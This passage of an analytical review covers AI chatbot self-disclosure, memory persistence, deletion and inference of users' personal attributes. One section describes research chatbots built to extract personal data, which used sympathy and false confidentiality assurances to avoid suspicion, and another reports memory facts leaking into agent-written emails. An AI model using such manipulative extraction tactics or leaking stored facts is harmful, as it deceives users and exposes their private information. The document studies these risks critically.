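The soldiers disclosed more to the interviewer than on the anonymous form, but Lucas and colleagues promised confidentiality in both cases, so the difference needs another explanation. They credit rapport, but the soldiers always completed the form first and may have remembered more by the time of the interview. The wording may also have contributed, because the interviewer asked them to "tell me about any bad dreams", which invites an example, while the form offered only yes or no.

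A second study, which analyzed data from 126 service members and veterans, used the interviewer's wording on the form as well. The difference was smaller, with an average of 1.21 symptoms reported to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, and could be due to chance. It was reliable only among people with milder symptoms on a separate checklist, who reported an average of .53 symptoms to the interviewer and .17 on the form. People with more severe symptoms reported them equally to the interviewer and on the form.

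### Rapport and reciprocity

The main alternative to the second premise is rapport, the feeling of being in tune with a conversation partner. On this view, people confide in a machine because it treats them as a good listener would, and they respond as they would to a person. This includes reciprocity, since people tend to reveal something about themselves when someone else does.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that people reciprocate disclosure even with a plain computer. As Themistocleous and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Disclosure decisions*, the computer introduced its questions with a fact about itself. For example, before asking "What has been your biggest disappointment in life?", it said that it could run at 266 MHz but rarely reached its full potential because most users never needed the speed. People disclosed more to this computer than to one that only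 asked the questions. They also disclosed more when the questions moved gradually from casual to intimate.

A processor's speed is not a secret, so the experiment suggests that the form of an exchange matters even when the computer reveals nothing of value. Themistocleous and colleagues tested related techniques on 1,276 people in the United Kingdom, using 18 questions about matters such as drug use and illness. Asking the most invasive questions last increased disclosure, as did explaining why each question was asked. An explanation gives people something in return for an answer, but it also makes the question seem more reasonable, so the benefit of giving information first does not always come from reciprocity.

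Fear of judgement and rapport often work in the same direction, but they predict different results in a few situations:

| Change to the machine | Prediction if fear of judgement matters most | Prediction if rapport matters most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hear that a person is operating it | They hold back | They disclose as much or more | More fear and impression management, in Gratch and colleagues |
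| It has a face | They hold back | They disclose more | Less disclosure to a face, in Lind and colleagues |
| It talks about itself | Little change | They disclose more | More disclosure, in Moon |

Other experiments complicate the first two rows. *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior* (Kang and Gratch, 2014) describes earlier research in which von der Pütten and colleagues compared an automated figure with an avatar controlled by a person. People's social responses did not differ between the two, but people told longer stories to a figure that reacted visibly as they spoke. In their own experiment, Kang and Gratch found that people revealed more information that was moderately intimate when a computer interviewer moved realistically and also talked freely about itself, using a back story that presented it as a computer program.

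Rapport may matter more for mildly personal information and fear of judgement more for shameful information, which would reconcile these results. Someone describing their hobbies or a disappointment at work risks little and benefits from an attentive listener, whereas someone admitting to drug use risks more and may not want to see a face. None of these experiments varied both rapport and sensitivity, so this explanation is tentative.

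Reciprocity also has limits. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews studies in which a chatbot's self-disclosure led users to disclose more, and notes that the benefits depend on whether the disclosure seems relevant and appropriate. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), greater self-disclosure by a robot had the opposite of the expected effect, possibly because people did not see its remarks as genuine sharing. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) had 193 students talk to an AI counsellor. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closer to it if it disclosed a little about itself, but less close if it confided deep emotions. When it looked human, deeper disclosure generally helped.

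### Chatbots that ask for personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested chatbots built to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four ways of behaving. An ordinary chatbot simply chatted. A direct one openly asked for personal details, and a helpful one answered the user's question before asking. A reciprocal one also offered sympathy and stories about other people's experiences, and assured users that it did not judge them and would keep what they said confidential.

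People chose their own topics and learned the purpose of the study only afterwards. A program counted the personal details in each conversation, and its results closely matched a researcher's check of 60 conversations. All three types of data-seeking chatbot obtained far more personal details than the ordinary chatbot. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports an increase of up to 12.5 times. Most of the increase probably came from simply asking, since the ordinary chatbot rarely requested personal details. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often disclosed sensitive details such as health conditions and income.

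The direct and helpful chatbots obtained the most personal information, with no reliable difference between the two. The reciprocal chatbot obtained less than either, although it asked about as often. King's College London calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes not arousing suspicion. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and saw less risk in it than in the direct and helpful ones. No one reported discomfort with it, whereas people expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot.

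Suspicion led some people to lie. Zhan and colleagues checked participants' answers against the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 had given false information. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or the helpful chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. A user who doubts a chatbot may therefore keep answering but stop telling the truth, and counting the details disclosed would not reveal the change.

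In another comparison, people could volunteer personal data on a form in return for more personalised replies. Only 24% disclosed anything on it, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that sought personal data. Neither group had a human listener, so fear of a human judge cannot explain the gap. Ignoring a question in a conversation takes more effort than leaving an optional form blank, and may feel rude. An agent that asks about the employee's absence could similarly get more information than an optional box on a sick-leave form would.

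The trial doesn't settle whether belief or rapport put people at ease, because the reciprocal chatbot both offered sympathy and made promises about judgement and confidentiality. A version that offered sympathy without making those promises would have helped to separate the two effects.

### What users believe

Interviews can show what users believe, but not which beliefs cause them to disclose. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. Ten mainly used the app Replika. Chiu and Foote looked for people who had confided in their companions, and most of the 15 had, so the sample probably leans towards people who felt safe confiding.

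Users tended to believe that nobody was judging them. One found it easier to talk to Replika about problems "because she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". The same user saw "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody", because a companion has no contact with the user's friends. That was a sensible view of a companion app, but it would be mistaken for an agent that can write to those friends.

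They were much less sure about the companies. One user said they worried more about the company behind the technology than about the technology itself, and expected the provider to keep a copy of any chat they deleted. Others trusted the company, or thought their data too unimportant to matter. Several used false names, and some withheld their full names or photographs, so they were not simply assuming that they were anonymous.

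These users generally didn't believe that the chatbot would forget, either. Many liked its memory, which made the relationship feel continuous, and several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. Several described confiding more as their companions remembered more, which would be unexpected if disclosure depended on the belief that nothing would be kept.

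This was not a controlled comparison, and people who stay with a companion for months are likely to be those who enjoy being remembered. In a better test of memory, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to seek relationship advice for five days from a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their survey answers, or one that had neither. Patterns of disclosure differed between the kinds of personalisation, but feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Participants learned only at the end which version they had used, so they had to guess what the chatbot would keep.

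*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) came closer to testing the belief that nothing will be kept. It presented a chatbot as either a stranger or someone familiar. Users found the stranger more anonymous and less judgemental, while the familiar chatbot sometimes seemed intrusive unless they had first shared some harmless facts with it. But presenting the chatbot as a stranger changed beliefs about retention, anonymity and judgement at once, so their effects can't be separated. The study also focused more on how people perceived disclosure than on what they disclosed.

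### Which beliefs have evidence behind them

The belief that nobody is judging me at the moment has the best support. When Gratch and colleagues changed this belief while holding anonymity constant, fear fell. Evidence from the sealed-envelope technique is consistent with this. The effect is modest, and Lind and colleagues' work with animated faces suggests that people can still feel watched without believing that anyone is watching.

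Some evidence suggests that people disclose more when they believe nobody knows who they are. Soldiers seem to admit more on anonymous forms, and users of AI companions make some effort to hide their names. But anonymity usually also keeps an answer from reaching an employer or a record, and none of these studies separates the two effects.

None of these experiments changed only the belief that a remark will not be kept, or only the belief that it will not be passed on, and then measured what people revealed. It is plausible that either belief leads people to disclose more, particularly soldiers with careers to protect, but so far this is an assumption.

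An agent's memory contradicts the belief that a remark will not be kept, and its connectors and action rights make the remark easier to pass on. They do much less to undermine the belief that nobody is judging the user now, because usually no person is watching as the user types. This belief has the best evidence and remains the closest to true with agents, which weakens the argument about them. The employee could be right to feel unjudged, mention the depression for that reason, and still be wrong about where the remark might end up. Correcting that mistake might change what the employee says, but the experiments so far show little about how much.

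### The value of candour

Disclosing less can also do harm. Doctors with incomplete information are more likely to misdiagnose an illness or prescribe the wrong drug, according to Pacific Standard. Gratch and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who hides the side effects of radiation for fear that the oncologist will lower the dose. The oncologist needs to know about them to adjust the treatment properly. Lucas and colleagues suggest that virtual interviewers could also help people be honest with financial planners, who cannot give sound advice without knowing their clients' real debts.

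In Lucas and colleagues' second study, the virtual interviewer made the most difference for people with mild symptoms, whom an ordinary questionnaire is most likely to miss. If their answers to the interviewer were accurate, a system that made them more guarded would have hidden a problem while it was still small. Anonymity can encourage candid answers, but it isn't enough, because no one can offer treatment to a soldier with nightmares without knowing who that soldier is.

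## Persistence: how a remark becomes a stored record

An employee may mention a depressive episode to an agent without anyone judging them as they type. Whether the agent can still use the remark later depends on persistence, meaning how long the remark stays available after the conversation and in what form. AI companies can keep the same remark in four forms, and deleting one often leaves the others in place.

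### Four kinds of record

The chat log is a transcript of the user's exact words and the system's replies. Google deletes chats with its Gemini assistant after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

A saved memory is a short statement about the user, such as "User is vegetarian", that the system stores separately from the original chat. OpenAI added saved memories to ChatGPT in April 2024. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, keeps short files organized by topic, which users can read, edit or delete, according to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

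A background profile is a description of the user that a system compiles from many conversations and keeps revising. This process takes its name from *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement. ChatGPT has had a version of it since April 2025. At first it ran alongside saved memories, and the 2026 version is good enough to replace them.

Training data are the examples a company uses to adjust a model. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on. By default, it does not train on content from business accounts.

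| Record | What it might hold about the employee | What the user can see | If the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The exact words | All of it | It goes, apart from copies the company keeps for review, safety or legal reasons |
| Saved memory entry | "User is on sick leave with depression" | The entry, in the settings | It stays |
| Background profile | A few lines about health and work | A summary | It should change after a delay |
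| Training data | Possibly the whole conversation | Nothing | A model that has already trained on it stays the same |

### From remark to record

Suppose the employee typed the remark to ChatGPT. In the saved-memory system, the model writes entries during the conversation by sending a sentence to a storage tool called "bio". It does this when the user asks it to remember something or when a detail seems useful for later. The model generates the wording, so "I've had a depressive episode and can't face work this week" could become "User has depression". That entry would omit the dates and the reason for mentioning the episode, which remain in the transcript.

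Dreaming is a background process that draws on past chats without a cue from the user, combines what it finds and updates the result as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This could be an improvement for the employee, since a profile that dates the episode to November is more accurate than an entry that describes them as depressed indefinitely. But a dated episode is also medical history, which the employee may not want ChatGPT to keep.

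When the user later asks for something, ChatGPT looks for stored context if it seems likely to improve the answer. The context can come from past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search, such as adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under the answer, but the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

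Claude also saves information during the chat, but by default it leaves out health, ethnicity, religion, politics and similar topics. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a notice appears only the first time Claude leaves something out for this reason, and the user can then choose to include such topics. Claude never saves criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

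If this works as described, the depressive episode would not enter Claude's memory unless the employee agreed. It would still be in the chat log, which Claude can search on paid plans. Claude's chats also share one memory with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks. As an example of the benefit, Anthropic says a user can ask Cowork to draft an update for their manager without having to say who the manager is.

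### What ChatGPT saved about real users

To study what ChatGPT stores, two research groups have asked users to export and donate their data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. It found 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 people.

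Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user seemed to ask ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT appears to have saved the other 96% without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports almost the same result for a larger group from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where about 95% of 7,051 entries from 766 users did not follow a recognisable request.

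Both groups looked for requests by searching the user's message for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". This misses requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I can't eat gluten", and requests made several messages earlier. The example terms that Dash and colleagues list are all English, although many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Zaman and Hoque added Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings, but did not cover Nigerian languages such as Hausa. The search can also wrongly count "how do I save money?" as a request.

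Such errors would have to be very large to change the result. If Zaman and Hoque's search had missed three out of every four requests, more than 80% of the entries would still have been unrequested. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may save details without being asked. But users may still welcome an entry they didn't request, and neither study surveyed users about whether they minded.

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check each entry against the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of the entries and special-category data, mostly about health, in 7%. The researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with the model only 74% of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

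Few of the entries were about health, but they were spread over many people. The paper reports that 35% of participants had health information in memory. This appears to mean 35% of the 65 people with any entries, because the paper also reports that 91% had personal data in memory, and 91% of all 80 participants would be more than 65 people. If so, about 23 people had health information stored, a little over a quarter of the whole group.

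At the time, OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues see a conflict between this policy and their findings. OpenAI now warns on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

### How much health information people type

Saved entries are only a small part of what people tell ChatGPT. Zaman and Hoque also examined the chat logs, which covered 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people up to February 2026. They used an AI model, Llama 3.3, to search the users' messages for personal health information, and it detected some in about 21% of conversations. Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions and judged 94% correct.

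Most of this information was mild. In 14% of all conversations it was rated low risk, which covers diet, exercise, or an age given for context. About 3.6% of conversations were rated high or extreme risk, for example because they named a clinic or mentioned a stigmatised condition. The main concern in roughly 1.7% of conversations was mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use, and the employee's remark would belong in this group.

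The researchers also told the model to assume that any symptom or drug a user mentioned was the user's own, unless the user said otherwise. So some of the 21% will be students doing homework or people asking about a parent. The 8% in *Chatbot Confessions* is lower partly because that analysis used a different definition, and presumably also because people avoid sharing their most private conversations.

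Zaman and Hoque report health information in 41% of memory entries, about twice the rate in the chat logs. That figure is doubtful because they also scored 82% of the entries as posing no risk, a score meant for text with no personal health data. The most likely explanation is that many of the 41% contained only an age or occupation, which the study counts as health information when someone mentions it in a medical question. Based on the risk scores, about 18% of entries had health content, slightly less than the share of conversations that did.

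They also argue that memory turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Their evidence is a set of examples, which an AI model rewrote to protect the users' identities. One reads "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". An entry like this has no date, so a cough from one week in January could look like a chronic complaint in June. But the entry still describes symptoms, not a diagnosis, and the study did not measure how often ChatGPT turned one into the other.

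The study's counts also give no indication that the most sensitive material is more common in memory than in conversations. High and extreme risks made up about 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries. Symptoms were the main concern in about 3.4% of conversations but only 1.8% of entries. ChatGPT may have left many symptoms out, or it may have recorded some of them as conditions.

Both studies covered the older saved memories. Zaman and Hoque report that OpenAI had made a memory summary the default by September 2026. They also report that, as far as they could tell, the data export no longer included memory entries. If so, researchers can't repeat either study on the new system, although they can still send it questions from outside.

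### What users can see of their own record

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, did that with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion app Replika. They invented two people, each with about 83 personal facts, from an address to a history of drug use. They made the facts unusual so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess. In June and July 2026, using free accounts, they mentioned the facts while making ordinary requests, such as for help with an email, and did not ask any product to remember them.

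They then deleted the chats, left the memory in place, and looked for the facts in three ways. They read the product's memory page if it had one, asked general questions such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about each fact by name. These are the shares of the 83 facts that turned up at least once:

| Product | On the memory page | In reply to a general question | In reply to specific questions |
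|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the facts than the memory page showed. Jarin and colleagues sometimes shorten this to "20%", which a reader could mistake for the share that users can see. The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude's page contained as many facts as specific questions could recover, while the pages for Gemini and Copilot contained none.

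A user checking what information ChatGPT has about them would naturally open the memory page or ask a general question. In this test, the page showed about 44% fewer facts than specific questions did, and a general question revealed about 56% fewer. Even specific questions did not always work. Copilot answered that it did not have one invented person's date of birth, then gave it when asked in another way. The employee could therefore ask whether an assistant has a record of the depression and be wrongly told that it doesn't.

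This gap comes partly from how the products work. A background profile has no fixed list of entries to display, and OpenAI says its summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. Users cannot check or correct the omitted details, though there may be good reasons to keep the page short.

ChatGPT retained 91% of the health facts without being asked to remember any. Claude retained the fewest facts overall but all of the financial ones. The Claude results may describe an old memory system, because Anthropic moved its users to a new one in 2026 and let them export their old memories until 9 September. The audit used only two invented people and no paid accounts, so the exact percentages could easily differ for other users.

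### What survives deletion

To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete both the entry and the chat where the information first came up. OpenAI also advises removing the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. For the employee, this could include the sick-leave email, if it mentions the depression and is in the sent folder of a connected account.

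Some controls do less than a user might assume. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a subject less often but does not delete the source. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Anthropic says that deleting a chat with Claude does not delete the memory entries that came from it. The company's older system did remove deleted conversations from its summary.

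Companies may also keep copies that the user cannot delete. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats, and Google keeps those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. It disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. A court can order a company to keep chats for longer.

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion by clearing both the chats and the saved memories, waiting 48 hours, and asking about each fact again. ChatGPT still answered 27% of the specific questions correctly, Copilot 24% and Replika 13%. Claude answered fewer than 1% and Gemini none, although Gemini revealed a few facts when the researchers used less direct prompts. Among other facts, ChatGPT still revealed a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and that one of the invented people had come out as gay.

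With only the chats deleted, ChatGPT had answered 35% of the questions correctly and Copilot 25%, so clearing the saved memories as well made only a modest difference for ChatGPT and almost none for Copilot. Much of the remaining information was probably stored somewhere the delete buttons did not clear, at least not immediately. A background profile is an obvious candidate for ChatGPT, but the researchers could not inspect the system to check.

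The 48-hour wait is also short, since OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off. The test shows that deleted facts could still come up two days later, and repeating it after 30 days would show whether they go away. Until then, someone who deletes a remark shortly before lending out a laptop or giving an agent a new task has reason to be careful.

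Deletion is harder still once a model has trained on a chat. In draft guidance quoted by Jarin and colleagues, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office warns that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model. Turning off the training setting therefore protects future chats better than past ones.

### A stored fact in an email

Jarin and colleagues call all five products agents, but only Gemini would send an email by itself in their tests. They used Gemini to test whether a stored fact could reach someone outside the conversation. They counted a leak only when the email contained a fact not mentioned in the current session, which must therefore have come from memory. The facts stored in the test accounts came from pasted text with cues such as "remember", which generally led the products to store more.

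Gemini put the fact the researchers were looking for into the email 31.9% of the time. Over repeated attempts, 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. The leaked facts included a home address, an emergency procedure after a miscarriage, and heavy drinking with blackouts. Gemini leaked a smaller share of identifiers such as passport and social security numbers, about 10%.

The test shows that a fact can pass from memory into an email to someone else without the user mentioning it that day. It does not mean that a third of ordinary emails would reveal a secret, because Jarin and colleagues wrote prompts to draw out particular facts. They describe the result as a proof of concept. An agent writing a routine email about a meeting has much less reason to bring up a miscarriage.

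The employee might not mention their depression when asking the agent to write the sick-leave email, but might have mentioned it in another chat weeks before. If the agent recalls it and includes it to make the email more persuasive, the manager could still find out. Wording the request carefully would not prevent this, because the employee has already told the agent. They would have to read the draft before it is sent, or tell the agent not to use what it remembers.

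### What a user could reasonably expect

Memory makes an agent more useful and saves users from repeating themselves. OpenAI's examples include a photographer who asks about flashes for "my photography setup" and gets products that fit their camera, and a vegetarian who doesn't have to mention their diet every time they want a recipe. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which counts as health information but is worth remembering when a user wants help planning meals.

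Memory can help more with painful subjects than with cameras. Someone with recurring depression may not want to explain it again whenever they ask for help with work, and each explanation adds another copy to the chat logs. An assistant that remembered could also suggest a lighter schedule or notice that a plan is too demanding. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT recalls facts and follows preferences better with dreaming than with its earlier systems. Its tests measure whether ChatGPT uses what it knows correctly, but not whether people wanted it to remember.

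Users' expectations seem to vary with the product. Zaman and Hoque cite earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive remarks stayed within one chat. The companion-app users Chiu and Foote interviewed knew their chatbots remembered them, and many liked it. People would be disappointed if a chatbot that acts as a friend forgot them, while someone who asks for help with one email has less reason to expect the chatbot to bring up later why they wrote it.

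Few people should be surprised that the chat log is stored, since they can see it in the app. A saved entry is unsurprising if the user asked for it, and probably also if it records a harmless preference. It is harder to argue that the user expected an unrequested entry about depression, particularly while OpenAI's documentation indicated that ChatGPT would not save such things unprompted. A person could read every help page and still not know what a background profile contains, because users can see only a partial summary of it.

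Default settings matter because many people never change them. Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for personal accounts, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes Gemini's memory setting as on by default. All three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats, which add nothing to memory, though Google keeps them for 72 hours. These chats help only if the employee opens one before typing, but people often mention something private partway through a routine request.

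Users have the clearest reason to expect that information they delete will be gone. A short delay while the company's systems catch up is understandable, but if an assistant can still retrieve a diagnosis two days after the user has cleared everything, most people would not consider it deleted, even if the company's help page allows for a delay.

How long an agent needs to keep a remark also depends on the task. To deal with the manager's reply, the agent has to remember the dates of the absence and that it asked for leave. It doesn't need to keep a record of the depressive episode, though the employee could still choose to have it do so if that would help later.

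## Inference: what an agent concludes beyond what was said

An agent's record can also contain things the user never said. Suppose the employee never mentions depression but, over a month, asks the agent how to sleep better, has it keep Tuesday mornings free of meetings, and asks how long a doctor's note can cover an absence. Each request has an ordinary explanation, but an agent that remembers all three could conclude that the employee is in treatment.

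### Stated, implied and inferred

A person states a fact by putting it into words, as in "I have depression". They imply it when an ordinary listener would understand it without being told, as in "my psychiatrist has changed my tablets again". A listener infers an attribute when they have to add general knowledge or combine several remarks to reach it. The line between implying and inferring isn't sharp, because a listener who knows more needs fewer hints.

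*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between what a system remembers of a user's messages and what it concludes from them. In its example, Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the model can infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

In one study, researchers built a tool that uses exported ChatGPT histories to draw conclusions beyond what users said, and 18 regular users rated 215 conclusions about themselves. The users judged 77% of them accurate and were generally more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were uncomfortable with 22 conclusions they considered wrong and 15 they considered right. The conclusions came from the researchers' tool, and ChatGPT itself may have drawn different ones.

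Software can blur the difference between what a user said and what a model guessed. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to list a user's attributes, with a confidence score and a short reason for each. Scores of 0.9 and above are for attributes that are "explicitly stated or very clear", so a strong guess can score as high as a statement. If a system kept the scores but not the reasons, an agent that later read a high score could not tell whether the user had chosen to share the fact.

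### Did the user disclose it?

Disclosure requires telling, so users disclose what they state and usually what they imply, but not what an agent infers. The employee who wants Tuesday mornings free has disclosed a scheduling preference. What the agent infers from it is, in the terms of contextual integrity, a different type of information. Users can set conditions on what they tell an agent, but not on an inference they don't know about.

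The answer is less clear once the agent tells the user its guess, which the user may let stand, correct or refuse to discuss. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated what happens next.

### How the record sharpens

In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 simulated users, and four other models took turns as the agent. Each user had 24 attributes, such as age, income, citizenship and disability, taken from one respondent to a US Census Bureau survey. Each user brought the agent 80 everyday requests, one per session. After every session, the agent's model added a summary to the user's record.

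In the memory condition, the agent could read this record during later sessions. In the other condition, the record grew the same way, but the agent never saw it. After every fifth session, the model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Leakage was the share it got right, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59% with memory and 53% without. The gap matters more than the levels, because a model with no information about a user could still guess some attributes correctly by choosing the most common value. Memory did not increase leakage from the start. Conversations with memory were shorter, so the record initially grew more slowly. For one model, leakage was lower with memory for about the first half of the sessions.

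Kaneko and colleagues traced the gap to a loop, which one of their simulated conversations illustrates:

1. The user mentions changing shifts, and the summary records it.
2. In a later session, the agent takes the shift work for granted in its reply.
3. The user goes along with this and adds a new detail.
4. The next summary records the detail, and the agent can build on it.

When the agent had memory, 38.1% of its responses carried forward a value that came only from an earlier session. The agent might state the value, ask the user to confirm it, or presuppose it by giving advice that suits only some people.

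The timing suggests that these responses caused the extra disclosure. In the first session, when the memory was still empty, users gave an exact value in about 14% of their messages in both conditions. Their opening messages in later sessions, written before the agent replied, also differed little between conditions. After the agent had replied in those sessions, 18.5% of messages contained an exact value with memory and 12.1% without. Memory did little to make users raise new subjects, and most of the newly exact values concerned something the user had already hinted at.

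Each mention of an attribute by the agent also seems to have made later mentions and disclosures more likely. In a follow-up, another model edited the agent's responses for ten sessions to remove every mention of certain attributes. If a mention affected only the user's next message, first-time disclosures of exact values should have fallen by about 9 per 1,000 attributes. They fell by 21, from 58 to 37.

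### Letting a guess stand, correcting it or refusing

People often ignore an assumption that is beside the point of the conversation, so a user who lets a guess stand, even a correct one, has not necessarily agreed with it. The simulated users let 66% of the agent's mentions pass without comment, and they left 68% of the wrong values from earlier sessions unchallenged. Since silence was about as common after a wrong value as after mentions in general, it was hardly evidence that a guess was right, and it should not count as disclosure. Some of the agent's unchallenged guesses ended up in the summaries, although the model had instructions to record only what the user said.

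Correcting an agent's wrong guess usually reveals something true. Someone who tells the agent "No, I'm divorced" has disclosed their marital status because of the agent's mistake. Only 3% of responses with memory carried forward a wrong value from an earlier session. Users corrected 31% of these values, while 45% went into the new summary uncorrected and 33% reappeared as the model's next guess. In another condition, where users were instructed not to state their attributes and a filter rejected messages that did, users corrected only 3% of the wrong values, and 52% reappeared.

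Refusals were rare except in this filtered condition, so the figures on refusing come from there:

| Sensitive value | Refused to discuss it: users with the value / others | Next guess correct, users with the value: no refusal → refusal | Next guess correct, others: no refusal → refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 21% / 7% | 27% → 41% | 90% → 71% |
| Not a citizen | 24% / 5% | 23% → 39% | 94% → 80% |
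| Disability | 18% / 6% | 29% → 38% | 86% → 74% |
| Unemployed | 15% / 6% | 24% → 31% | 91% → 83% |
| Low income | 12% / 5% | 33% → 37% | 75% → 68% |

After a refusal, the model guessed the sensitive value more often, which exposed more of the people who had it and mislabelled more of those who didn't.

Some of this shift is justified. Suppose 10 in 100 users have no health insurance. At the rates in the table, about 2 of those 10 would refuse to discuss their insurance, and so would about 6 of the 90 insured users. A quarter of the people who refuse would be uninsured, compared with a tenth of all users, but guessing that someone who refuses is uninsured would still be wrong three times in four. If insured users refused as often as uninsured users, a refusal would reveal nothing about whether someone has insurance, so refusing protects people better when those with nothing to hide also refuse.

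A person who refuses has disclosed only that they don't want to discuss the subject. The figures are also associations, because Kaneko and colleagues did not assign refusals at random. Who refused depended on what Claude treats as sensitive, which may differ from what people treat as sensitive.

### Changing what the agent says

The most promising remedy was an instruction to the agent. It could still use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in earlier sessions. But it was not to state, presuppose or ask the user to confirm any of the 24 attributes unless the user raised that attribute in the current conversation. Kaneko and colleagues compared this with software that removed revealing details from users' messages or from the stored summaries. These are the averages for two of the models, with quality rated from 1 to 5:

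| Condition | Responses that mention an attribute | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31% | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 54% | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, with the instruction to the agent | 12% | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, with details removed from messages | 35% | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, with details removed from summaries | 39% | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The instruction reduced leakage to the level without memory. Helpfulness did not fall, but coherence dropped by 0.3, a little under a quarter of the gain from memory. Responses score higher on coherence when they build on what the user said earlier, so some loss was to be expected. Removing details reduced leakage further but eliminated most of the gain in coherence.

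The instruction prevents the record from becoming more precise but doesn't erase what is already there. It also worked less well against one stronger model, Kimi K3. From one set of records, it guessed 53% of the attributes without memory, 62% with ordinary memory and 58% with the instruction. The instruction covers disability and health insurance but not illness in general, so protecting the employee would require a broader version, which nobody has tested.

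Simulated users may also be more compliant than real ones, who might object when an agent presumes too much. Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a pilot in which eight people each had 30 conversations about their own lives, alternating between memory on and memory off every five sessions. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes, such as age or occupation.

By the end, the model had guessed between three and six of the eight attributes correctly for each person. For all eight people, it made more of its first correct guesses in sessions with memory than in sessions without. Seven people had at least one correctly guessed attribute that they did not recall stating. The participants let 80% of the agent's mentions pass, which suggests that the simulated users' silence was realistic. The pilot supports the direction of the effect, but eight people are too few to measure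 its size. The pilot also did not test whether wrong guesses persist or whether the instruction works with real people.

### Logs without self-descriptions

A model can infer personal details without running in an agent loop, because an ordinary chat log contains many clues. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They had Llama 3.3 remove messages in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages.

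The guesses were scored with F1, which combines how often the model's guesses for a group are right with how many of that group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always guessing the largest group. For most people, the model guessed country or gender correctly from the first 5% of their history and did not change its guess later.

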